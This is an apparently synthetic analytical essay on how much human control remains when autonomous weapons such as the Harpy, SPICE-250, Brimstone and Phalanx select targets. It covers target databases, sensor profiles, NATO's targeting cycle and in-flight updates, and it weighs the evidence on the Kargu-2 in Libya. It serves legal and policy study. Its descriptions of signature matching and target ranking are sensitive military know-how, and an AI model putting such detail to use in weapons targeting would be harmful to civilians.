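# Human control over target selection in autonomous weapons systems

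## What a target database is and who may be attacked

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. It is an unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. According to the international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a crew launches the weapon into an area that planners have fixed in advance. The weapon carries a library of known hostile signatures, which are descriptions of enemy radar emissions. It searches for emissions, compares any it detects with the library, and attacks on a match without anyone confirming it. At launch, nobody needs to have seen the radar that the Harpy will hit, or even know that it is there.

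Before that launch, people chose which emissions count as hostile, where the weapon would search and when to launch it. Deciding what kind of thing the weapon may attack is a *category choice*. People did not make the *individual choice*, which is the decision to hit this particular radar and not the one across the valley. In a Harpy attack, a comparison between sensor data and the library determines which radar is hit. How much this matters depends a good deal on what the library holds and whether the things it describes have since changed.

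A target database is the stored data that a weapon or software checks possible targets against. It may be a library of signatures, a list of places or a list of people. A weapon with a data link may also receive a *real-time update*, which is a change, received after launch, to the database, the target's description or the target's recorded status. Without an update, the weapon uses the data its crew loaded, however old.

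### Weapons that select and software that advises

The most quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Once activated, such a system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The 2012 text had "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that "human" was deleted, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the deletion changes little. The definition also includes operator-supervised systems, so a weapon can count as autonomous even if someone is watching it and can switch it off.

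The Pentagon contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. One official example of a specific target group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the Pentagon's wording leaves unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. The wording may also change, since a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

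*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2025, describes an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the system strikes when its sensors register something (heat, shape, speed, weight, a sound, an electromagnetic signal) that fits a generalised "target profile". The ICRC concludes that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

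The ICRC and the U.S. Department of Defense both define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Both definitions include the Harpy, which Just Security dates to the early 1990s and calls arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The ICRC also counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a person or vehicle sets them off with no human decision at that point. The Department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes mines but covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. States have argued at the United Nations for more than a decade over which weapons an international definition should cover.

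A *target profile* is the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, developed the concept in a 2019 discussion paper. The profile turns a human intention into something a machine can test, in practice a pattern of sensor data that stands in for the target. For an anti-personnel mine, the pattern might be any weight above 10 kilograms, and for an anti-vehicle mine, any weight above 150 kilograms. Some torpedoes use an acoustic signature, and some anti-armour munitions detect a hot object of the right shape.

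The things that fit a target profile may differ a lot from the things a commander means to hit. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. The commander wants to hit enemy armoured vehicles, but civilian cars also have hot engines, so where the two share a road the weapon could seriously harm civilians while working exactly as designed. A narrower profile reduces this risk, but the weapon will then fail to recognise some real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it.

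A *decision-support system* may use much the same data as an autonomous weapon, but it applies no force itself. It proposes or ranks targets, or sorts the information about them, and people decide. Project Maven, a US programme, runs software over drone video and satellite imagery to detect and classify objects for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly combines telephone, imagery and location data to generate target suggestions. For Sari, the difference is that at least one human decision stands between a decision-support system's output and any use of force.

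In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare how errors in the two kinds of system lead to harm. When an autonomous weapon misidentifies something, the mistake can kill at once. When decision-support software makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a person acts on it. That human step is sometimes a solid safeguard, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction can blur depending on how a force deploys the systems, and that a person who relies too heavily on the software may end up passively approving whatever it recommends.

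### What a match means

When a sensor reading matches a signature in the library, the match shows only that something in the search area resembles a type of military equipment. If the match is for a radar, it does not show which radar it is, what is beside it or whether destroying it still serves any purpose. A match is also weaker evidence in a town, where many other things might produce a similar reading, than on an empty sea.

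A list of places works differently. A cruise missile with preset coordinates flies to them and explodes. It only has to match its position to the coordinates, and does not need to examine what is there. Article 36 calls this applying force to a "where and when" rather than to a "what". The commander judges that the intended target is at a given place at a given time, and the target can be anything with a position. Sari points out that such weapons cannot select targets, so a weapon that carries only coordinates falls outside both definitions of an autonomous weapon system. A human chose the individual target, and the strike depends on the accuracy of the record. If the intelligence was wrong, or the building has changed hands since, the missile still hits the preset coordinates and destroys the wrong thing.

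It is not always possible to tell from the hardware alone which kind of attack is under way. An anti-radiation missile homes on radar emissions. When fired at one known radar, it uses those emissions only to improve its aim. If the crew widens the settings so that the seeker may take any radar of a given class within a search area, the missile works roughly like the Harpy. Sari makes this point in a footnote, but it deserves more prominence, because a change of settings can shift the choice of individual target from a person to a machine without a new weapon being built.

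A database of people can hold names or profiles. With a list of names, a match means that the system has detected a marker of identity, such as a face or a phone number. The match is useful only if the marker belongs to the person on the list and that person is the one now carrying it. According to reports on Habsora summarised by Sari, the system checks that a flagged phone number is in the same place as a specified address. This confirms a correlation between a phone and a building but does not establish who has the phone.

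When a profile describes people, a match means that someone looks or behaves in a way the profile's makers associate with a hostile group, such as by carrying a long object or moving with armed men. Nobody had that individual in mind beforehand. The profile is least reliable as a proxy in this case, because people vary far more than radars do.

In both cases, a match does not establish that an attack would be lawful. A name is on a list because someone earlier reached a conclusion about that person, and the match shows only that the person, or the phone, is here now. Habsora is a decision-support system, and the autonomous weapons now in service, according to the ICRC, typically attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Much of the evidence about databases of people therefore comes from software that advises humans, and applying it to weapons that strike on their own requires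 further argument.

### The principle of distinction

Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, the parties to a conflict must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, whatever weapons they use. This principle of distinction prohibits them from directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects.

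An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally contribute by their nature. A hotel contributes only while troops are staying in it, and a civilian lorry only while an army is using it to move soldiers. The ICRC concludes that equipment which is military by nature carries a lower risk of error for an autonomous weapon, because its contribution varies less over time. A database of radar signatures fits the law about as well as any database can, but a database of lorry shapes would fit it badly, because a lorry carrying soldiers has the same shape as one carrying fleeing civilians.

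Whether a person may be attacked depends mainly on four statuses. A *combatant* is a member of a state's armed forces, other than medical and religious personnel, whom the enemy may generally attack because of that membership. A *member of an organised armed group* belongs to the fighting forces of a non-state party to an armed conflict. Lawyers dispute the test for membership, and the Red Cross requires a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. A *civilian taking a direct part in hostilities* loses protection from attack for as long as they do so. A person *hors de combat* is out of the fight because of surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, and may not be attacked.

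These categories can overlap. A combatant who collapses from a wound is still a member of the armed forces but is now protected from attack, so a correct record of membership may not be grounds for firing.

Direct participation is also hard to store in a target database because it can depend on a person's purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft counts as direct participation if the thief takes the weapons to help the enemy, but it is an ordinary crime, and the thief remains protected from attack, if the aim is to sell them for personal gain. Camera footage would look the same in both cases. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties in this field, anyone whose civilian status is in doubt must be presumed a civilian.

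### The questions and the evidence

When people define a category of target and a machine finds the specific one, the machine's share of the choice depends on the limits people set. The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. A commander who confines the search to a small patch of sea at a known hour may leave the machine very little to decide, while a broad profile, a large area and a long flight leave it a great deal.

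A target database can record a person's group membership, which tends to last longer than a single act. But a wound or a gesture of surrender can give that person legal protection from attack within seconds, and the stored entry will not change.

Target databases are arguably better suited to attacks on combatants than to attacks on civilians who take part in the fighting. Soldiers belong to an organisation and usually wear its uniform, while a participating civilian may look like everybody else and be a lawful target only briefly. The ICRC is sceptical about both kinds of attack, because it finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

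The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds. Military doctrine shows how an armed force tells its staff to choose targets, but not how they choose them in practice. Descriptions of weapons, which often come from the company selling them, show what a system can do but are a poor guide to how it is used. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack.

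Legal argument can establish what a rule requires once the facts are known, but the facts have to come from other sources. Reported cases provide some, unevenly. A United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in 2020 with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Some analysts took this to mean that the drone had attacked with full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes. Even an undisputed case can establish only that something is possible, not how often it happens. Experiments can measure frequency, if people and software are assumed to behave under fire roughly as they do in a test. The positions of states show what governments say they would accept, but a draft text from negotiations is not binding on any of them.

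## How armed forces choose targets and what a database hands to the machine

Armed forces seldom choose a target in a single decision. In a planned operation, staff begin with a large pool of people, places and equipment and narrow it in several rounds, with different people deciding in each. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes this as a six-phase cycle, from the commander's guidance to an assessment of what the attack achieved. Sari reads the cycle as a series of filters that apply different tests, including political, military and legal ones. If that is right, the question of whether "the machine selects the target" is too coarse, because a machine can take over one filter while people keep the others.

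A mobile rocket launcher is a useful example to follow through the targeting cycle. It is military by nature, so its legal status is relatively clear. But its crew can move and hide it, and a sensor may misidentify a lorry as a launcher.

### From political guidance to attack

Governments decide which kinds of target their forces may attack before anyone looks for a particular launcher. In NATO, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who commands the alliance's operations, proposes broad target sets, and the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, approves them. NATO's examples include missiles, ground forces and electric power. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation, then states what attacks should achieve. An annex to the operation plan sets out what counts as positive identification and who may approve attacks on which targets.

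The next step is discovery. An analyst might spot a long vehicle under trees on a satellite image. NATO may already have a record of it, because the alliance keeps an integrated database of all the entities in its area of intelligence interest. That database includes hospitals and churches as well as missile sites, and an entry does not mark anything for attack. An entry in the Harpy's library works more like an instruction to attack. People who say "the target database" could mean either one.

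In the development stage, analysts record the vehicle's identity, location, function, significance and description. They then work out what the enemy would lose with it and how the enemy might make up the loss, although for military units the commander decides whether to do this further work. Intelligence staff also carry out quality control by checking the accuracy of the material behind the record. NATO requires this check to be coordinated at least one level of command above the task force, so that people other than the strike's planners also judge the intelligence. If the record passes, the launcher goes on the *candidate target list*.

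The launcher is still only a proposed target until a Target Validation Board validates it. The task force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether attacking the launcher would serve the commander's objectives and comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. If the board validates the launcher, it joins the *joint target list*, which holds validated targets that nobody has yet approved for attack. The commander may also put it on the *restricted target list*, a subset for targets with conditions attached. A restriction might forbid an attack while the launcher is beside a dam, and it must specify how long it lasts and who may lift it.

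The *no-strike list* holds things that international law or alliance policy protects. The task force commander normally owns the list, but a request to remove an entry goes to a board at the alliance's supreme headquarters.

Even a correct entry on a no-strike list can need interpreting. Suppose a crew hides a launcher in a church that still holds services. Under NATO's text, forces may attack a listed building only once its protected function has ended, so the church would keep its protection. The United States entered a formal reservation to this passage because it holds that a building loses its protected status when it is put to military use, even if its original function continues. The United States and an ally could therefore treat the same church differently while using the same list.

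Once the launcher is on the joint target list, staff work out which weapon would be effective against it and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. The air, land and other components of the force nominate targets on a *target nomination list*. Staff merge the nominations in order of priority, and the task force commander approves the result as the *joint prioritised target list*. This approval is the decision to attack, since NATO defines the list as a formal order to engage. Each component then receives its own *prioritised target list*. Member states can still veto the participation of their own forces.

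By the time an aircraft arrives, the launcher may have gone. *Positive identification* is the military step, just before attack, of confirming with reasonable certainty that the person or object in view is a valid target. Crews may do this by eye, with electronic sensors or, for people, with biometric devices. NATO gives identification two components, function and location, so the crew needs to establish both that the object is a launcher and that it is in the wood now. The crew should cancel or suspend the attack if the object turns out not to be military. The legal duty of verification overlaps with positive identification but is distinct from it. After an attack, staff assess the result and may recommend taking the launcher off the prioritised list. If nobody removes a destroyed launcher, it remains listed for attack.

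NATO's doctrine does not show how carefully staff follow its steps. A validation board could spend an hour or ten seconds on a target, and the written procedure would be the same. NATO requires formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, especially in the phases that cover validation and approval. Those records would be far better evidence, but the alliance routinely classifies target material as secret, so outsiders are unlikely to see them. Reported failures of target lists may be the nearest substitute. The United States has also directed its personnel to follow national doctrine where it differs from NATO's, so NATO's doctrine is an incomplete guide even to how the alliance's most powerful member intends to work.

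### When there is no time for the full cycle

NATO uses *dynamic targeting* when there is no time for a board to review a target, such as a launcher that moves into the open an hour before it can fire. The attack usually takes place within the current 24-hour period. The launcher may already be on the joint target list, or it may be unexpected. Staff work through a shorter sequence that NATO calls find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. They detect the launcher, establish its exact position and keep watching it. At the "target" step they check the restrictions and obtain approval, and then they attack. Staff apply much the same tests as in the deliberate cycle, but faster and often with less information. According to a 2018 American manual quoted by Sari, they may not describe such targets in the same detail.

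Commanders compensate by writing criteria in advance. NATO provides a sample table for time-sensitive targets, and two of its five rows concern vehicles that carry and launch ballistic missiles. If a loaded vehicle is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, the instruction is to "engage immediately with any available asset". Each row also gives an authorised level of collateral damage and the level of risk to friendly forces. The task force commander has the authority to approve attacks on both kinds of launch vehicle.

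Most of such a row could be programmed into a weapon. It contains a category (launch vehicles), a condition (loaded) and a trigger (within range), all of which a commander settled before any particular vehicle appeared. If the weapon then attacked without further authorization, the commander would no longer approve the attack on the particular vehicle. The other entries would remain, but some would have to be converted into features a sensor can measure. An officer can judge from a picture whether a launcher is loaded, but a weapon needs a measurable sign of it, which a tarpaulin might be enough to hide.

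When even the short sequence takes too long, the troops on the spot decide whether to fire, which NATO calls combat engagement. Comparing an autonomous weapon only with the deliberate cycle at its most thorough would therefore be unfair. Sari regards finding and hitting members of a category as much closer to dynamic targeting.

### Three ways to divide the choice

Sari distinguishes three arrangements. A weapon may strike one target that people selected beforehand, search for members of a category that people defined, or run the whole selection process itself. The table applies these arrangements to the rocket launcher.

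| Choice | One preselected target | Search within a category | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kinds of thing forces may attack | People | People | People, through general guidance |
| Which features mark a launcher | People | People | Machine |
| Which launcher to attack | People | Machine | Machine |
| Whether the intelligence is reliable | People | People, for the category and its profile | Machine |
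| Whether this vehicle is a valid target | People | Machine, by treating a match as the answer | Machine |
| Final recognition before impact | People before launch, sometimes with a seeker to refine the aim | Machine | Machine |

When a target is preselected, people choose both the category of target and the individual target. The commander has approved a specific launcher at a specific location, and the missile only has to reach it, even if a seeker refines its aim. The negotiating text before the United Nations group on autonomous weapons in June 2026, which Sari quotes, excludes systems for which the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

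A search within a category, as with the Harpy, is the most important arrangement in practice. People set the profile and the search area, and according to Sari, a positive match then serves as validation and approval for the attack.

Validation, approval and positive identification are separate steps in the deliberate cycle. Different people carry them out at different times, and each step is a chance to catch an error, such as a crane mistaken for a launcher. In a category search, a single comparison replaces all three steps for the individual vehicle. The lawyer on the validation board considers launchers in general. There are no sources to check on the particular vehicle, only a sensor reading, and any estimate of the harm around it comes from judging the search area as a whole.

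Sari would reply that people still do much of the selecting, because they set the category and its criteria, so target selection is not fully automated even in a true autonomous weapon. This is correct, and for launchers the choice of category does settle much of the selection. But this reply concerns the process as a whole. The last comparison matters more to a lorry driver in the search area, and the machine makes that comparison alone.

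Even if there is only one launcher in the valley and the commander knows it is the one the weapon should hit, the weapon can still mistake something else for it. A commander who narrows the search leaves the weapon fewer possible targets, but it still has to recognise the right one.

If a weapon ran the whole process, people would supply little more than objectives. The machine would find the launcher, work out its importance, assess the intelligence, validate the target and confirm it before striking. Sari considers this unrealistic for any weapon now in the field. Such a weapon would need on-board computing close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to the wider intelligence network, and the ability to assess how reliable a source is, something current machine learning cannot do reliably. Sari adds that the United Nations panel's account of the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, even if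 accurate, does not establish that they did any target development, quality control or formal validation.

That argument is strong against a single drone but weaker against a network, because the steps need not all happen on board one aircraft. Sari finds that automated tools are used for tasks at every stage of the cycle, from discovery to execution, though no existing system connects them all. If headquarters software nominated and ranked the launchers, and weapons struck them without a human decision in between, the whole process would be automatic even though no single machine ran it. Limited on-board computing would then matter much less. Judging the credibility of sources would remain hard, and a force in a hurry might skip it.

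### Updates after launch

The division of choices between commander and weapon may change after launch. A weapon that circles for hours can receive new data or produce its own, and a "real-time update" can affect the commander's decision in very different ways. NATO's targeting cycle doesn't separately address changes that reach a weapon in flight. It does specify who may amend the target lists, who ranks the targets and who sets the criteria for identifying them, and updates can be assessed against those responsibilities.

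In the simplest update, a person adds or removes an entry. If friendly troops capture the launcher, for example, an authorized officer deletes it from the weapon's list. A human still makes the choice, provided that the message reaches the weapon. Additions need more care. In NATO's cycle, a new target normally goes through validation and approval, and a coordination board must validate changes to the targeting database. An officer who sends a new entry straight to a circling weapon has made a human choice but may have skipped those checks. If the entry is a class of vehicle, the officer has chosen only the category, and the weapon still selects the individual vehicle. On a no-strike list, adding an entry protects something and deleting one exposes it to attack.

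A network may instead send new positions for a target already on the list. If a drone has kept the launcher in view since the commander approved the attack, the new coordinates show where that same launcher has moved, and the commander's choice of that individual target still stands. NATO has staff track targets continuously partly to maintain positive identification.

Now suppose that the drone loses sight of the launcher behind a hill, and ten minutes later software links a vehicle on the far side to the old record. The weapon receives a set of coordinates, as before, but this time they depend on the software's match between the two vehicles. If the match is wrong, the update has put a different vehicle under the original approval. Even if the match is right, the launcher may have moved from a wood to a village, and staff estimated the harm to civilians only for the wood. The target would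 still be the one the commander chose, but part of the reasoning behind that choice would no longer apply.

A weapon may also re-rank its candidate targets, for example when it finds three vehicles that fit the profile. In NATO's cycle, ranking is part of the commander's decision and reflects the commander's priorities. A weapon that only applies a rule the commander wrote, such as "loaded launchers before empty ones", carries out that ranking, although its software still has to classify launchers as loaded or empty. But if the software ranks targets by an estimate of military value that it calculates, or by the confidence score of each match, its ranking replaces the commander's.

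If a commander has approved all three launchers individually, changing their ranking changes only which one the weapon attacks first. The ranking matters more if the commander approved only the category, because it then determines which launchers the weapon attacks. A loitering munition with a single warhead attacks only the target it ranks first.

The most far-reaching update is one in which the system changes its own target profile. For example, software that encounters rocket launchers under camouflage nets might loosen its criteria to keep detecting them, and the looser criteria might also match some lorries with covered loads. The commander's order would still be to attack "rocket launchers", but the weapon would attack a wider range of objects without anyone having decided that it should. In NATO's terms, the system would have rewritten the criteria for positive identification, which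 belong in the operation plan. It would have replaced part of the human choice of target category, the one choice that a category search was supposed to leave to people.

A change that makes the profile stricter is less dangerous to bystanders, but it also departs from the order, and the commander may be counting on the weapon to stop a launcher that no longer fits the profile. A force could avoid the problem by letting the system propose a new profile and requiring a person to approve it before it takes effect. That would require a working data link and someone with time to review the proposal, and a force may have chosen an autonomous weapon because it expected to have neither.

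## What documented weapons store, update and decide

Few outsiders have seen these weapons at work, and the public record consists largely of brochures, press releases and interviews with sales executives. Watts and Bode (2023) gathered such material on 24 loitering munitions in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, and they ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. They had not used the weapons or watched them being tested, and they could not tell whether any armed force had used the autonomous features that the makers advertise.

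Manufacturers' accounts of their weapons are least reliable on human control, because a company may want both to impress buyers and to reassure critics. Statements that don't help sell the weapon are more credible.

### The Harpy

Before launch, the Harpy's crew loads a flight route or satellite coordinates for the loitering area, along with the library of radar signatures. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) reports that the crew may also load rules for ranking targets. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can carry several such mission plans at once.

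The weapon then flies to the area and turns on its seeker when it arrives, so it should ignore any radar it passes on the way. Sources differ on how long it can search. Watts and Bode cite the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), for an endurance of nine hours. SIPRI gives the same figure for the Harpy NG specifically, while an analyst cited by Sari puts the search at two and a half hours. The figures probably describe different versions. The difference matters because a crew that judged an area free of civilians at launch might still be relying on that judgement nine hours later.

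Over the area, the seeker searches preset frequency bands, and the Harpy dives at an emitter whose signal matches one in its library. If it finds none of its top-ranked targets, it is supposed to move on to secondary ones. Users can program the Harpy NG to ditch in a designated area if it does not find its main target.

If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy automatically breaks off its attack and resumes circling. A radar crew can therefore save itself by switching off, but a radar that is off cannot guide missiles, so the attacker still gets much of what it wanted. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a similar weapon, can reportedly fly on for more than 500 kilometres in case the radar comes back on.

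The abort is a very limited real-time update, in which the weapon's own seeker detects only whether the target radar is transmitting. If a bus full of refugees stops beside the radar, the emission stays the same and the attack goes ahead. If the Harpy resumes its search and picks up another matching signal, that signal could come from the same radar or a second one of the same type, since both would match the library.

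Around 2000, IAI developed a data link for the Harpy that would let an operator designate a target remotely. But *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the 2023 report that accompanies Watts and Bode's catalogue, concludes that outsiders cannot verify whether or when armed forces operate the weapon autonomously or manually.

IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" and mentions neither the library nor the abort. Those details come from the company's website and the trade press, and later studies repeat them. Several respectable publications agree on how the Harpy works, but much of that agreement traces back to the manufacturer, so it is weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

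Some of the brochure is plainly salesmanship. IAI claims "over 40 years of field operational experience", which would mean it started no later than 1985, but SIPRI dates the development of the first loitering weapons to the late 1980s and early 1990s. The company may be counting its earlier work on drones and missiles. It also claims "unmatched mission success in combat" without giving figures. The basic sequence of search, match and dive is more credible because it is simple, decades old and suited to attacking radars whose positions are unknown.

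### The SPICE-250

The SPICE-250 is a winged bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Aircraft such as the F-16 carry it in racks of four and can release it up to 100 kilometres from the target. It stores two kinds of data, each for a different purpose.

For fixed targets, the bomb stores reference images. According to Janes, a defence publisher, it compares its camera view on approach with these images, which lets it correct its course when an enemy jams satellite navigation. People have chosen the target location, and the matching helps the bomb reach it.

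For moving targets, the SPICE-250 bomb stores features of a type of vehicle. Valpolini (2019), in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*, reported the company's announcement that it had tested automatic target recognition. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Rafael marketing executive Gideon Weiss explained that users upload three-dimensional models of the targets, which a deep-learning algorithm uses to distinguish, for example, a target convoy from vehicles it has been trained to ignore. Weiss added that recognition is more robust when the modelling data represents the real target more accurately. This is one of the more believable statements in the public record, since it amounts to admitting that the bomb may perform poorly against vehicles unlike its models.

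The sources are less clear about what the pilot chooses before release. In *Spice-250 Gets AI Update*, Donald says the pilot assigns a target type to the bomb. In the press release that Sari quotes, the pilot selects a type and then allocates a target to each weapon. If the pilot gives only a type, the software chooses the individual target. Sari treats assigning a specific target as standard use. C4ISRNET's question to Weiss also assumed that a human had selected the initial target.

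After release, the bomb sends video back over a two-way data link. Weiss said a person can abort the attack or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact. A pilot could react to a bus beside the target, which a Harpy working alone cannot do. This works only if the link holds and someone watches the video, which may be hard with four bombs in the air.

C4ISRNET asked whether the software would pick a secondary target if it could not find the first. Weiss did not answer yes or no, but said users would decide, under their own policies and rules of engagement, how to apply the weapon and what recognition probabilities to require. According to the article, automatic selection of a secondary target might become part of a future upgrade if enough customers wanted it, so in 2019 it was an option under discussion and not a documented capability. If Rafael did add it, a customer's settings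 would determine whether, after a failed search, the bomb hit no target or attacked something no person had picked.

Rafael describes a bomb that "learns", and Weiss's account suggests that this learning happens between flights. The rack on the aircraft records images from each attack, and engineers can use them to improve the models for later missions. People then have a chance to check the new model, though nothing in the account shows that they do. This is less alarming than Sari's worry that "learns" could mean the weapon rewrites its own target profile.

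Sari then asks readers to assume a use well beyond what is documented, in which a system like the SPICE-250 searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown at launch. It classifies each object it finds, ranks those that qualify, divides its attack among them and tracks each chosen target until it strikes. People would still set the categories, profiles, required level of certainty and ranking criteria. Sari does not claim that any air force has used the bomb this way. The scenario is plausible engineering and useful for testing the law, but it is not evidence about the weapon Rafael sells.

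### Defining features and learned stand-ins

The Harpy detects the emissions that an air-defence radar must produce to find aircraft. Sari argues that the weapon therefore confirms a target by the feature that defines the category. The SPICE-250 relies on less direct evidence. Its sensor detects a vehicle's visible and thermal appearance, and its software determines whether that appearance resembles the models it learned from. Appearance is a proxy for what matters legally, which is whether the object is a military one that forces may attack, so a match is only as reliable as the link between an object's appearance and its legal status.

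Emissions also reveal more about a target's current state than its shape does. A radar stops emitting when its crew turns it off, so a weapon that matches emissions gets at least a little current information about what the target is doing. A launcher keeps its shape after its crew has abandoned it, after friendly troops have captured it, and sometimes after an earlier strike has wrecked it, so matching its shape mostly shows what the target is or used to be.

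An emission signature identifies a type of radar but not its operator. If two armies, or the enemy and a neutral neighbour, use the same type, the signal alone will not distinguish their radars, so the crew has to rely on the boundaries of the search area. An enemy could also set up a decoy transmitter.

A stand-in for a target can be made without machine learning. The Norwegian company Kongsberg makes the Naval Strike Missile and the related Joint Strike Missile, which look for ships. According to SIPRI, operators use photographs of ships to create silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, partly by hand, and store them in a target library. The missile's infrared seeker then compares a ship's features with the library to identify the ship's class. Operators also set limits in advance on where the missile may fly and engage, and can reprogram these limits for different rules of engagement.

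Kongsberg told a defence conference that the chance of the missile inadvertently attacking a civilian ship was close to zero. SIPRI repeats the company's claim without citing a test or describing the conditions it covers. The claim may be right for a warship on open water, which looks little like a tanker, but telling ships apart would be much harder in a crowded strait with poor visibility.

Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile uses high-resolution radar to search for armoured vehicles in an area its operator assigns. The operator assesses the risk to civilians there before launch, and the missile reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Several Brimstones fired together can coordinate so that they do not all hit the same vehicle. In 2017, SIPRI called it the only guided munition in service, excluding loitering munitions, that could select its own targets. How it ranks targets is probably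 classified.

Designers and armed forces seem to have trusted weapons to select targets by their emissions more than by their appearance. SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service in 2017 that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves. All four were Israeli, and their fully autonomous mode appeared to be reserved for attacks on air defences. For other targets, such as armoured vehicles, crews seemed to prefer a mode that let a person monitor the camera and call off the attack.

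The same division appears within one weapon, IAI's smaller Mini Harpy. It has a radar seeker and a camera, and IAI offers it with a person in the loop or fully autonomous. Watts and Bode quote trade-press reporting that links the autonomous mode to targets that emit signals and the supervised mode to targets that do not. The radar seeker can also point the camera at a possible target so an operator can look at it before approving the attack.

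Caution about civilians or the limits of the software may explain this pattern. Recognising vehicles on camera was harder than recognising a radar signal, but camera recognition has improved since 2017. If technical limits caused the restraint, better recognition would remove it.

In 2016, Azerbaijan hit a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh with a Harop, a relative of the Harpy that has a camera. An Armenian defence spokesman said seven people died and described the passengers as military volunteers. SIPRI reports that Azerbaijan's forces used the supervised mode, so a person apparently picked the bus. Brimstone's software, as its makers describe it, would have rejected the same vehicle because buses are not valid targets. This bus was attacked because of who was aboard, which cannot be determined from its shape.

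### Phalanx

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft. According to Sari, it entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. During an engagement, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target without operator input.

The Phalanx relies on parameters that people set for what counts as a threat, whereas the Harpy has a library of enemy equipment. Speed and course are the obvious parameters, since an object flying very fast towards a warship is dangerous whoever made it. The Phalanx is closer to the Harpy than to the SPICE-250 because it responds to something the target is doing. Its radar also follows the target continuously, so the data update immediately if the target turns away.

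In 2018, the United Kingdom argued at the United Nations that systems like the Phalanx do not really select targets, because they detect a target using parameters that a controller specified and cannot both detect and select one through their own reasoning. The argument has some merit, since a person decided in advance what the gun would fire at. But people also set the Harpy's library and search area. If human-set parameters are enough to exclude the Phalanx from the category of weapons that select targets, it is hard to see why they would not exclude the Harpy too.

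A better reason to worry less about the Phalanx is that crews use it to defend one ship against objects that are military by nature, usually where few civilians are present. It fires at what comes towards it and does not search a distant area for targets. A crew near a busy air route would have more reason to worry.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. Its reputation as the first autonomous weapon to hunt people rests largely on a few sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel described an offensive that forces allied with the government in Tripoli began on 27 March 2020. It wrote that remotely piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted the retreating opposing troops and their supply convoys. It added that these autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack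 targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The passage establishes little. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a piloted drone carried out any particular attack. The panel describes munitions that did not need a data link, but it does not report that an operator had no link, or did not use one, when a drone struck. It does not identify any strike by a Kargu-2 or anyone killed by one. The "significant casualties" it mentions shortly afterwards were losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. The passage also does not describe what the drone had stored, so readers cannot tell whether it was matching vehicles, people or map coordinates.

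The date of the reported use is also less certain than people usually assume. Sari places it in March 2020, but the panel gives that month as the start of the offensive. The panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020, according to its table of embargo violations.

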